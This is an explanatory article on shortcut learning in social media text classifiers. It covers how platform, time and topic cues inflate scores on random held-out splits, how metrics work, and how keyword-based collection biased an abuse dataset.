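# Shortcut learning in social media text classifiers: why scores on one dataset fail on other platforms, periods and topics

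## What a text classifier learns and what a shortcut is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. On social media the writing is usually a post, and there are often two classes, such as abusive and harmless. Researchers and platforms build these programs to find abuse, flag misinformation and rumours (claims that circulate before anyone has confirmed them), detect sarcasm, tell bots (automated accounts) from people, and estimate from someone's posts whether they are depressed.

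A classifier can score well on any of these tasks for the wrong reason. If most abusive posts in a dataset come from one forum and most harmless ones from another, the classifier can get most answers right by recognising the forum. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. Such a classifier may do worse on posts from another site or a later year, where the features that identify the forum may no longer predict abuse.

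### From labelled posts to a classifier

Most text classifiers are trained by supervised learning, using example texts that people have labeled with the right answers. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides the method into four parts: a way of turning each text into features (numbers that describe it), a function that turns the features into a probability for each class, a loss function that measures the error on the training examples, and an algorithm that reduces the loss.

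One of the simplest text classifiers is logistic regression on a bag of words. Each word in the vocabulary is a feature whose value is the number of times the word occurs in the post. Word order is ignored. The classifier multiplies each count by the word's weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In a classifier that detects abuse, for example, "idiot" might have a weight of 2.0, "thanks" a weight of −1.5 and every other word a weight of 0, with a constant of −1.0. A post containing "idiot" once then has z = 1.0 and a 0.73 probability of being abusive. Adding one "thanks" lowers z to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier labels the post harmless.

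Training sets the weights, which start at zero, so the first post gets a probability of 0.5 whatever it contains. If a person has labelled that post abusive, the algorithm raises the weight of each word in it by the learning rate times the error times the word's count. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 0.5, every word that occurs once gains 0.05, whether it is the insult, the name of the forum or a word from that day's news. Over thousands of posts, the increases and decreases roughly cancel for words about as common in both classes, so their weights stay near zero, while words that occur mainly in one class keep their weight. The procedure does not test why a word occurs with a class. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a model of this kind to film reviews and found a large positive weight on "spielberg", because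 Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews. The name of the action star Steven Seagal counted more heavily against a film than the word "failure" did.

A fine-tuned transformer works from richer features. A transformer is a neural network that takes in a text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each one a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it. Its makers first train it on a great deal of unlabelled text; the person building a classifier then adds a small classification layer on top and continues the training on labelled posts, which is the fine-tuning. Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, used this arrangement with BERT, a model from 2018 that many of the older studies of social media text also use. The bag-of-words model cannot tell "you are not an idiot" from "are you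 not an idiot", and a transformer can. On the other hand, anyone can print the linear model's weights and spot "spielberg" in the list, whereas the transformer's millions of weights offer no such list. (A third way is to prompt a large language model for a label, with no training set at all.)

The standard way to test a classifier on posts outside its training set is a random held-out split. Before training, the builder sets aside a randomly chosen part of the dataset, perhaps a fifth, and then scores the trained classifier on that part alone. The result is the in-dataset score. Cross-validation is a variant that makes fuller use of the data. It divides the dataset into, say, ten parts, trains ten times with a different part left out each time, and averages the ten scores on the left-out parts. Its usual form still draws every test post at random from the same collection as the training posts.

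### Reading a score

Take a test set of 1,000 posts, 100 of them abusive, and a classifier with these results:

| | Abusive posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as abusive | 60 | 30 |
| Classified as harmless | 40 | 870 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly, here 930 of 1,000, or 0.93. That is only 0.03 higher than the accuracy of a program that labels every post harmless. Jurafsky and Martin give a more extreme example, in which only 100 of a million tweets are about a company's pies, so a classifier that labels every tweet as unrelated to the pies is 99.99% accurate.

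Precision and recall measure performance on one class at a time. For the abusive class, precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, 60/90 or 0.67, and recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags, 60/100 or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two and here equals 0.63. The same calculation for the harmless class gives an F1 of 0.96, and macro F1 is the average of the two class scores, 0.80. For the program that labels every post harmless, macro F1 is only 0.47.

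Macro F1 is the figure most worth checking in a paper, because two formulas share the name. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) points out that some authors average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the averages. The two formulas give nearly identical results on the matrix above (0.796 and 0.797), but they can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz also shows that macro F1 changes with the class prior, the share of the data that belongs to a class, which complicates comparisons between datasets.

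ROC-AUC needs the classifier's probabilities as well as its decisions. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 makes the classifier catch more abuse but also flag more harmless posts. The ROC curve plots the share of abusive posts caught against the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The matrix above gives one point on this curve, with 0.60 of abusive posts caught and 0.03 of harmless posts flagged. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random abusive post gets a higher probability than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier can therefore have a good ROC-AUC and still make poor decisions if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

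### Shortcuts, overfitting and weak cues

The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as real use. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the objects can appear anywhere, because it learned position and ignored shape.

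A cue is any feature of a text that a classifier can use to predict the label, such as a word, tone, length or link. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but not in the task the dataset is meant to represent. For example, the word "spielberg" is a cue in a collection of film reviews that happens to favour the director, and it is a shortcut if the task is to recognise praise.

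Overfitting is a different fault from shortcut learning. Suppose three abusive posts in the training set contain the misspelling "definately" and no harmless post does. The algorithm gives the misspelling a positive weight, though the pattern is accidental. A random held-out split reveals the problem, because the misspelling appears in both classes of held-out posts or in neither, and the held-out score is lower than the training score. The standard remedy, regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, so a weight based on only three posts stays small. Neither safeguard does much about a shortcut. If a forum name occurs in thousands of abusive posts, giving it a large weight reduces the loss by much more than the penalty adds. The name also occurs in the held-out abusive posts, which came from the same forum, so the held-out score doesn't reveal the shortcut.

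An unreliable cue is not always a shortcut. Swearing is only a weak sign of abuse, because people also swear in frustration or among friends, but it is a real sign and probably remains one on platforms outside the training data. A shortcut can be a far stronger predictor within its dataset and have no predictive value elsewhere, so the size of a word's weight doesn't show whether the word is a shortcut. Wang and Culotta instead ask whether, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help decide the label. This judgement is less arbitrary than it sounds, since two people who sorted words on that basis agreed 96% of the time.

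Some cues are hard to classify as shortcuts or genuine signs. The names of ethnic groups can correlate with the toxic class because people harass those groups. Wang and Culotta count such names as spurious, since naming a group isn't an insult. Yet the same groups attract harassment on many platforms, so the cue may transfer rather well while the classifier still flags harmless posts that mention them. Zhu and colleagues treat common function words such as "I" and "the" as shortcuts in their experiments but concede that this depends on the task, and in depression detection frequent use of "I" could plausibly be a weak but genuine sign.

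Zhu and colleagues also put the distinction into a formula. They treat a text X as made of a shortcut part Xs and a task part Xt, and write the information that the task part carries about the label Y as

I(Y; Xt) = H(Y | Xs) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | Xs) is the uncertainty about the label that remains given only the shortcut features, and H(Y | X) is what remains given the whole text. To estimate the two terms they train one model on nothing but, for example, punctuation and function-word counts, train another on the full text, and subtract the second model's loss from the first's. A result of zero would mean that the shortcut features alone suffice. The method requires a list of suspected shortcuts in advance, and it assumes that the two parts of the text are independent. That is a lot to ask of social media posts, where the subject of an argument and the amount of abuse in it tend to go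 together.

A transformer can pick up cues much subtler than a forum name. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added such cues to short texts labelled with one of four emotions. In one version, a language model rewrote the texts so that formal wording went with some emotions and casual wording with others. Fine-tuned BERT then reached 89% accuracy on test texts with the same pattern, but 30% on texts with the pattern reversed. This test is harsher than most classifiers will face, because a cue is more likely to disappear on a new platform than to reverse. Still, the result shows that BERT had learned to use tone, which inspecting single words would not have revealed.

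Three kinds of cues recur in social media datasets because of how people assemble the data. Platform cues show where someone wrote a post. In an invented depression dataset, the depressed users' posts come from a discussion forum and the comparison posts come from a microblog. The forum posts are long and often end with "Edit:", while the microblog posts are short and full of hashtags, so a classifier can separate them without considering mood. Time cues show when someone wrote a post. If the bots in a dataset were active during one election campaign and the human accounts come from two years later, a classifier can identify a bot by a candidate's slogan. Topic cues show what a post is about. If the sarcastic posts in a dataset are mostly about politics and the sincere ones are mostly about cooking, a classifier can use the word "senator" to predict sarcasm.

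Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical classifier that relied on a shortcut closely resembling the platform cue. It detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

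### Where the concern came from

Computer vision researchers encountered the problem first. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took twelve well-known image collections, most of which were meant to be as varied as possible, and trained a simple classifier to name the collection each image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some of that accuracy is harmless, since a few collections specialised in street scenes or single objects. But when they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, the classifier still named the source 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They then trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. The average score was 53.4 on the same collection and 27.5 on the others.

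The likely causes that Torralba and Efros list include the choice of images, photographers' habits and disagreement over what a label means. They pay most attention to negative examples, which they thought their colleagues neglected. A dataset defines "car" partly through the pictures it includes as "not car", and if those are unrepresentative, the classifier learns the wrong boundary. The harmless posts in an abuse dataset serve as negative examples in the same way.

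Bigger and more varied collections did not solve this problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with three huge image collections from the web. A modern network named the source of unseen images 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Their control experiment separates a shortcut from overfitting. They drew several "collections" at random from a single one and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could only memorise individual images, and this became unworkable as they added more. With the real collections, more training images made the network better at naming the source of new ones, so it had found patterns that hold throughout each collection.

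The best-known early case in language research involves inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers built the SNLI dataset by writing one hypothesis of each kind for each premise they were given. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right, although the task should be nearly impossible without the premise. Always picking the most common class gets 34%. On MultiNLI, a later and more varied dataset, the classifier got about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common class.

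The hypothesis-only classifier succeeded because of the workers' writing habits. They often contradicted a sentence by adding "no" or "nobody", and many of the premises described photographs of dogs, so "cat" became a sign of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues called such traces annotation artifacts. They also tested how much three leading systems of the time depended on them. The best system scored 93% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 73% on the rest. Part of that difference would exist without artifacts, since examples that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others.

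The problem remains when language models write the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same experiment on three datasets of such hypotheses, and classifiers that were not given the premise again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also scored much higher on the other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, so the models' writing may well share some patterns.

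## Why a random held-out split rewards the shortcut

People who build classifiers usually train several and keep the one that scores best on the held-out posts. If the dataset contains a shortcut, that can be the classifier that relies on the shortcut most. The reason is probabilistic and has little to do with the type of model.

### What the held-out score estimates

Suppose every post carries some content c, meaning whatever in the text bears on its class, and a cue s, such as traces of the platform it came from. Its label is y. Suppose too that content and cue are independent given the label, so that among abusive posts, for example, the more hostile ones are no more likely to come from one platform than from another. Posts in the dataset then follow the distribution

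P_D(c, s, y) = P(y) · P(c | y) · P_D(s | y),

and posts in the task follow

P_T(c, s, y) = P(y) · P(c | y) · P_T(s | y).

Only the last factor differs. In the dataset, s and y are strongly dependent because the builder happened to collect each class from a different place, whereas in the task they are weakly dependent or independent.

A classifier f has an expected error rate, or risk, of R_D(f) on the dataset and R_T(f) on the task. A random split draws both the training posts and the test posts from P_D, so both parts contain the same dependence between s and y, and the error rate on the test part is an unbiased estimate of R_D(f). Adding test posts makes this estimate more precise. An accuracy of 96.8% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 test posts and about 0.06 with 100,000. But the builder wants to know R_T(f), and adding test posts does not bring R_D(f) any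 closer to it.

### An example with four features

In an invented abuse dataset, half the posts are abusive and half are harmless. A classifier receives four yes-or-no features of each post. Three concern content: whether the post contains an insult, whether it addresses someone directly and whether its tone is hostile. Each indicates the correct class 80% of the time. The fourth is a platform cue, which indicates the correct class 95% of the time because most of the abusive posts came from one forum. All four features are independent given the label.

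The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset weights each feature by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of posts in which the feature points to the correct class, and picks the class with the larger total weight. Logistic regression approaches an equivalent rule with enough training posts. Each content feature gets a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and the cue gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Two content features together weigh about 2.8, which is less than the cue, and three weigh about 4.2, so the classifier goes against the cue only when all three content features do.

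When the cue is right, this classifier errs only if all three content features are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. When the cue is wrong, it is right only if all three content features are right, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512. Its accuracy on the dataset is 0.95 × 0.992 + 0.05 × 0.512 = 0.968. The best classifier that uses content alone takes a majority vote of the three features, and its accuracy is 0.512 + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

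The content-only vote stays at 89.6% wherever the content features work equally well. The accuracy of the classifier with the cue depends on how often the cue still matches the class:

| How often the cue matches the class | Classifier with the cue | Content-only vote |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (the dataset) | 96.8% | 89.6% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 50% (the cue is uninformative) | 75.2% | 89.6% |
| 5% (the cue is reversed) | 53.6% | 89.6% |

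A builder who compares the two classifiers on a random held-out split will choose the one with the cue, because it is 7.2 points better there. It is 14.4 points worse where the cue is uninformative. A cue that loses some of its value elsewhere can still help, and the 80% row shows that in this example the cue does harm only when it matches the class less than 80% of the time.

The held-out posts do contain evidence of the problem. Out of 1,000, about 950 have a cue that matches the class, and the classifier that uses the cue gets about 942 of those right. It gets only about 26 of the other 50 right, while the content-only vote would get 45. This failure is hard to see in the overall accuracy, because 50 posts can't change it by more than five percentage points. A builder can score those posts separately, but has no reason to pick them out without first thinking of the platform as a possible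 cue.

The independence assumption simplifies the arithmetic but does not hold for real posts. The conclusion does not depend on it. A learner that minimises error on the dataset will generally use the cue as long as, within that dataset, the cue adds information about the label beyond what the content gives.

### Why more posts from the same source do not help

In the four-feature example, more training posts would bring the learned weights closer to 1.39 and 2.94, the weights that make the classifier fail elsewhere.

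The problem is worse when the cue always matches the class. Suppose every abusive post comes from one platform and every harmless post from another, and that careful reading would always give the right answer. A rule based on the platform and a rule based on the post's meaning then both have zero error on the dataset. They give different answers only for a harmless post from the first platform or an abusive post from the second, and the dataset has neither. Adding a million more posts from the same two sources would not separate the rules. If careful reading sometimes fails, as it does with most social media labels, the platform rule has lower error on the dataset.

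In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this for single words. They imagine someone who collects texts for a two-class dataset and has a slight bias about one word. Whenever the word appears in a text of the "wrong" class, the collector discards the text with probability r and draws another. If the word was originally equally common in both classes, the share of texts containing it that belong to the favoured class becomes 1/(2 − r). That is 67% with r = 0.5 and 91% with r = 0.9. The share doesn't depend on the number of texts, so collecting more in the same way doesn't reduce the bias.

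More data does make the bias easier to detect, and easier for a model to learn. If r is only 0.1, the word leans towards the favoured class in 52.6% of the texts that contain it. In 100 such texts, that is half a standard error from an even split, too small to notice, but in 10,000 it is more than five. Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, the inference dataset in which "nobody" and "cat" help predict the class, and found significant leanings even in ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". They then gave single-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, words with a strong statistical link to a class raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words that had the weakest link. For a model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very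 unnatural, so these figures may not apply to words in whole sentences.

More data can sometimes help, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when. They treat a learner as if it were looking for the shortest description of the labels. The length of that description is

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to write down the rule p, N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the average number of bits wasted per label because the rule is imperfect. A simple rule has a small L and a large D. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a rule based on content takes 5,000 bits more to write down than a rule based on the forum's name, but saves 0.1 bits per post. The content rule becomes the shorter description after 5,000/0.1 = 50,000 posts. Below that number the learner prefers the shortcut, and more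 data is the cure.

The same formula predicts a second switch in the opposite direction. Some cues to the source of a text are complicated, such as a platform's typical mixture of phrasing, length and punctuation. A rule that uses content and also identifies the source is longer still, but more accurate on the dataset, so with enough data the learner will adopt it. Marty and colleagues conclude that learners prefer a robust rule only between a minimum and a maximum amount of data, and that either switch can fail to occur. They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with an added colour (a simple cue) and an added watermark (a complicated one), and found that neural networks changed features in the predicted order. These results don't provide thresholds for social media posts, but they agree with Liu and He's finding that networks became better at naming an image's source as the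 number of training images grew.

### Why training finds the easy rule

In the four-feature example the cue improves accuracy on the dataset, so a good learning algorithm ought to use it. Neural networks also rely on cues they don't need. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. They define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. A feature is simple if one cut-off separates the classes, with every positive example above it and every negative one below. It is complex if positive and negative examples alternate in, say, five bands.

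To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled feature values across the test examples, which breaks their link with the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network did no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex features at once did not change its accuracy, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. They repeated the experiment with images of a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. Four well-known image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only useful clue.

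The result closest to the platform cue comes from a dataset in which the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while every complex feature always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed that feature, the same networks reached 100%. The preference for simple features can therefore reduce accuracy even on a random held-out split. However, the networks were small and the data artificial, and Shah and colleagues did not test their hypothesis that real shortcuts are simple in this sense.

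For text, the hypothesis is plausible. A forum's name is a single token, and a single weight is enough to use it. Abuse often depends on combinations: "not" and "terrible" can each appear in praise or in criticism, and only the pair settles which it is. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises earlier findings by separating a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input), and both affect which features a model uses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for a linear model with one content feature and one cue. If the cue matches the label with probability α, the model favours the cue when

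β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the sizes of the two features in the input. With α = 0.95, the cue needs to be only about 11% larger than the content feature, even though the content feature is always right.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can fail to learn combinations like "not" and "terrible" when a single cue usually matches the label. In the paper's model, the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither is informative alone. A third input is the cue. As a network with one hidden layer trains, its weight on the cue grows exponentially, and it soon classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin. Because errors drive training and few remain, the weights for the combination hardly grow. The network ends up almost always right on examples where the cue matches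 the label and almost always wrong on the rest, even with enough data to learn the combination if there were no cue.

This proof covers an extreme case, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays fixed, say at 5%, the network eventually learns the combination but also keeps the cue. A modest number of exceptions may therefore greatly affect what the network learns.

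Classifiers also use cues when the content is simple, so complexity can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied deliberately easy tasks. The content determines the label completely, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the cue has two values and is independent of the content given the label, as in the four-feature example. They found two reasons why a linear classifier still gives weight to the cue.

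One reason is geometric. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent (the usual training algorithm, which adjusts weights in small steps) tends towards the boundary that puts every training example at least a fixed distance on the correct side with the smallest possible weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed in real image data that separating more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger collection includes more borderline cases. Classifying every example by content therefore takes large weights. The weights can be smaller if the model puts some weight on the cue, which classifies most examples correctly, and adds small content weights just large enough to correct the few exceptions.

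The other reason is statistical and concerns the early steps of training. At the start, the classifier's predictions are equally uncertain for every example, so the weight on the cue grows in proportion to how often the cue is right minus how often it is wrong. For a cue that is right 95% of the time, this is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, against 1 for a content feature of the same size that is always right. The cue's share later shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 would halve it. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started with equal numbers of images in which the cue did and did not match the label, then copied the matching ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new borderline cases, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue.

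For a small experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier with the standard loss on 1,000 examples. Each example had one content feature that was always right, one cue that was right 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 features of pure noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but less than 40% on a test set with the cue reversed. It had used the cue for the 900 or so training examples where the cue was right, and had memorised the other 100 from their noise. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the cue matched the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't. In a random held-out split, the cue would still match the label in about 90% of examples, so the classifier would have scored roughly 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3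 = 0.84.

A classifier that used only the content feature would have scored 100% rather than 84%. When content fully determines the label, then, the random held-out split ranks the two classifiers correctly, but ordinary training never produces the better one, so the builder has nothing to compare with the 84%. When content predicts the label imperfectly, as in the four-feature example, the split ranks the wrong classifier first. Social media tasks are mostly of this second kind, because readers disagree about what is abusive, and the evidence that a post is sarcastic may lie in the conversation around it.

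These experiments all used numbers or images. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined a text model. Chew and colleagues took public comments labelled as toxic or not and filtered the training set so that every comment containing the word "people" was toxic. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, and compared its internal representation of "people" with those of other words. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "people" included "women", "person" and "citizens". Afterwards they included "stupidity" and "idiots". The model now represented a neutral word much as it represents real insults, so its final decision layer could no longer distinguish them. A perfect link between a word and a class is rare in practice, but Chew and colleagues report that the main findings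 also hold for weaker links.

### Which correlations are spurious

So far we have assumed we know which features are content and which is the cue. In a real dataset, someone has to decide this, and researchers disagree about what principle to use.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They argue that language understanding is a competency problem, which they define as a task where no single feature carries any information about the label, so that p(y | x_i) is the same for every class. In their view, even "amazing" should not count as evidence that a film review is positive, because the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and a competent reader waits for the context. This view is practical to apply because a statistical test can list every word that breaks the rule, without any judgement about individual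 words.

It also makes an assumption that most people who build classifiers would reject. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and they accept that someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately will find the correlation with "amazing" useful. A platform that wants to find abuse is in the same position, because removing the statistical link between insults and abuse would make its classifier worse on every platform.

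Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a toy language of sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". Suppose reviewers praise pizza in 80% of cases and criticise sushi equally often. Then "pizza" and "delicious" both predict praise, and both correlations count as spurious under Gardner's rule. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves a sentence's sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls the sentiment counterfactually invariant to the food, meaning that it would have been the same if the food had been different. He argues that correlations like the one with "pizza" deserve most concern, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine reviewers who use "delicious" as a complaint.

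A word can also pass Gardner's test even though changing it would change the sentiment. If reviewers wrote "wasn't delicious" often enough, "delicious" would be equally common in praise and in criticism. Every word in the toy language would be uninformative only if reviewers liked both foods equally and negated exactly half of their adjectives. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in a real dataset will correlate with the label, and that identifying which of these correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task.

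Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, had worked out the causal account in more detail. They write Z for a property that shouldn't affect the classifier's output, and X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

They name two ways in which Z and the label can become associated without either causing the other: confounding, where a third factor influences both, and selection, where inclusion in the dataset depends on both. Someone who builds a dataset by taking abusive posts mainly from one forum and harmless posts mainly from another creates an association by selection.

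Suppose that the causal structure and the class prior are the same in the dataset and the target setting, and that only the confounding or selection differs. Under some further conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest risk on the dataset is then also the best invariant classifier in the target setting. But invariance lowers the in-dataset score. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict whether shoppers had found a product review helpful, using training data in which only 30% of positive reviews counted as helpful. When they raised that share to 80% in the test data, BERT did worse than chance. Models trained to be less sensitive to sentiment held up much better, but they scored somewhat lower on data like the training data, so a builder with only a random held-out split would have rejected them.

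Counterfactual invariance can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe the same post with a different history. Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that can be checked if Z is recorded. When the association comes from selection alone and Z gives the classifier no legitimate information, an invariant classifier's output must be independent of Z among posts with the same label. Meeting this condition doesn't prove invariance, but failing it rules invariance out. In the four-feature example, the classifier with the cue fails because it wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless posts when the cue points to "harmless" and 48.8% when it points to "abusive". The content-only vote flags 10.4% of harmless posts either way.

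The condition depends on whether the text causes the label, as when annotators read a post and decide whether it is abusive, or the label causes the text, as when depression affects how a person writes. If the text causes the label and the association comes from confounding, the output has to be independent of Z across all posts, whatever their labels. Eisenstein notes that many tasks can be framed in either direction, so the data won't settle which one to use. The method also requires someone to name Z beforehand, so it doesn't protect against cues nobody suspected.

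A trained model may use only a few of the correlations in a dataset. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a spurious correlation much as Gardner and colleagues do, as a pairing of a label and an attribute for which P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), but it treats which of these attributes a model uses as a separate question.

### When a topic word is evidence

These definitions differ on topic words. On Gardner's view, every word is spurious, including topic words. On the causal view, a topic word is spurious if changing the topic would not change the label. A sarcastic remark about a senator would still be sarcastic if it were about a chef, so a sarcasm classifier should not rely on the word "senator".

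In hate speech, the target is part of what makes a sentence hateful, though naming a group is not hateful by itself. "They should all be driven out" is hateful about a religious group but harmless about wasps in an attic. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the label depends on but which don't determine it alone, are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Neither strict rule suits them, because making the word uninformative removes real evidence, and making the classifier invariant to it forces the same answer for the group and the wasps. Veitch and colleagues likewise point out that an invariant classifier discards any part of the text that is tied to both the topic and the label, even if that part would be useful everywhere. They leave it to the analyst of each problem to judge whether to call such a dependence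 spurious.

In depression detection, a topic can be a genuine but weak sign that the dataset exaggerates. People with depression may write about insomnia or medication more than others do, on any platform. If the builder took their posts from a support forum, those words will be far more common in the depressed class than elsewhere. Suppose such a topic word replaces the cue in the four-feature example, matching the class 95% of the time in the dataset and 60% of the time in the task. Its proper weight is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which is too small to change any decision made by the three content features, so accuracy in the task would be 89.6%. The classifier instead learns a weight of 2.94 from the dataset, and its accuracy in the task is 80.0%. The loss of accuracy comes entirely from the word's weight, which the builder can correct only by knowing something about how often people discuss the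 topic outside the dataset.

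## How data collection ties platform, time and topic to the label

Links between a cue and a class usually start with a practical decision about where to find examples. Abuse and talk of suicide are rare in a random sample of posts, and paying people to read posts is expensive. Dataset builders therefore search where the class is common, or they label posts by their source. Either choice can create a shortcut, and so can a few prolific authors or a gap between collection periods. Fairly simple checks can find all of these problems.

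### Keyword search

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Even at 3%, someone who wants 5,000 abusive tweets has to read about 167,000. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy avoided this in 2016 by searching Twitter for 17 terms they expected to occur with abuse. Over two months they collected 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither, according to *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020). By 2019 theirs was the most used dataset for detecting abusive language.

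Scores on the Waseem and Hovy corpus were suspiciously high. Wiegand and colleagues ran the same classifier, FastText, on six abuse datasets and measured the share of abusive posts in each that contained a word from a list of abusive words. In the other five datasets, macro F1 was lower when this share was lower, as expected, since abuse without such words is harder to recognise. Only 44% of abusive posts in the Waseem and Hovy corpus contained a listed word. The pattern in the other datasets suggests a macro F1 of about 71 out of 100 for that share, but the classifier scored 80.5.

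To find out why, they ranked the words in the corpus by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a class occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(w, abusive) = log₂ [P(abusive | w) / P(abusive)].

In their copy of the corpus, 35.3% of the tweets are abusive. A word has a PMI of 0 if the same share of the tweets containing it are abusive. If a word occurs in 200 tweets and 190 of them are abusive, its PMI is log₂(0.95/0.353) = 1.43, close to the maximum of 1.50. A word that occurs only once, in an abusive tweet, also reaches the maximum, so anyone using this check should ignore very rare words.

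The ten highest-ranked words were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". The search had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and most of those were sexist. In a second dataset, which its builders had sampled almost at random, the top ten words were all swear words, insults or slurs. Both datasets came from Twitter, so the platform can't explain the difference.

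A list of words shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a classifier uses it. Wiegand and colleagues therefore trained FastText on the corpus and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive. At most 25 of the 350 flags were therefore correct, a precision of about 7% at best.

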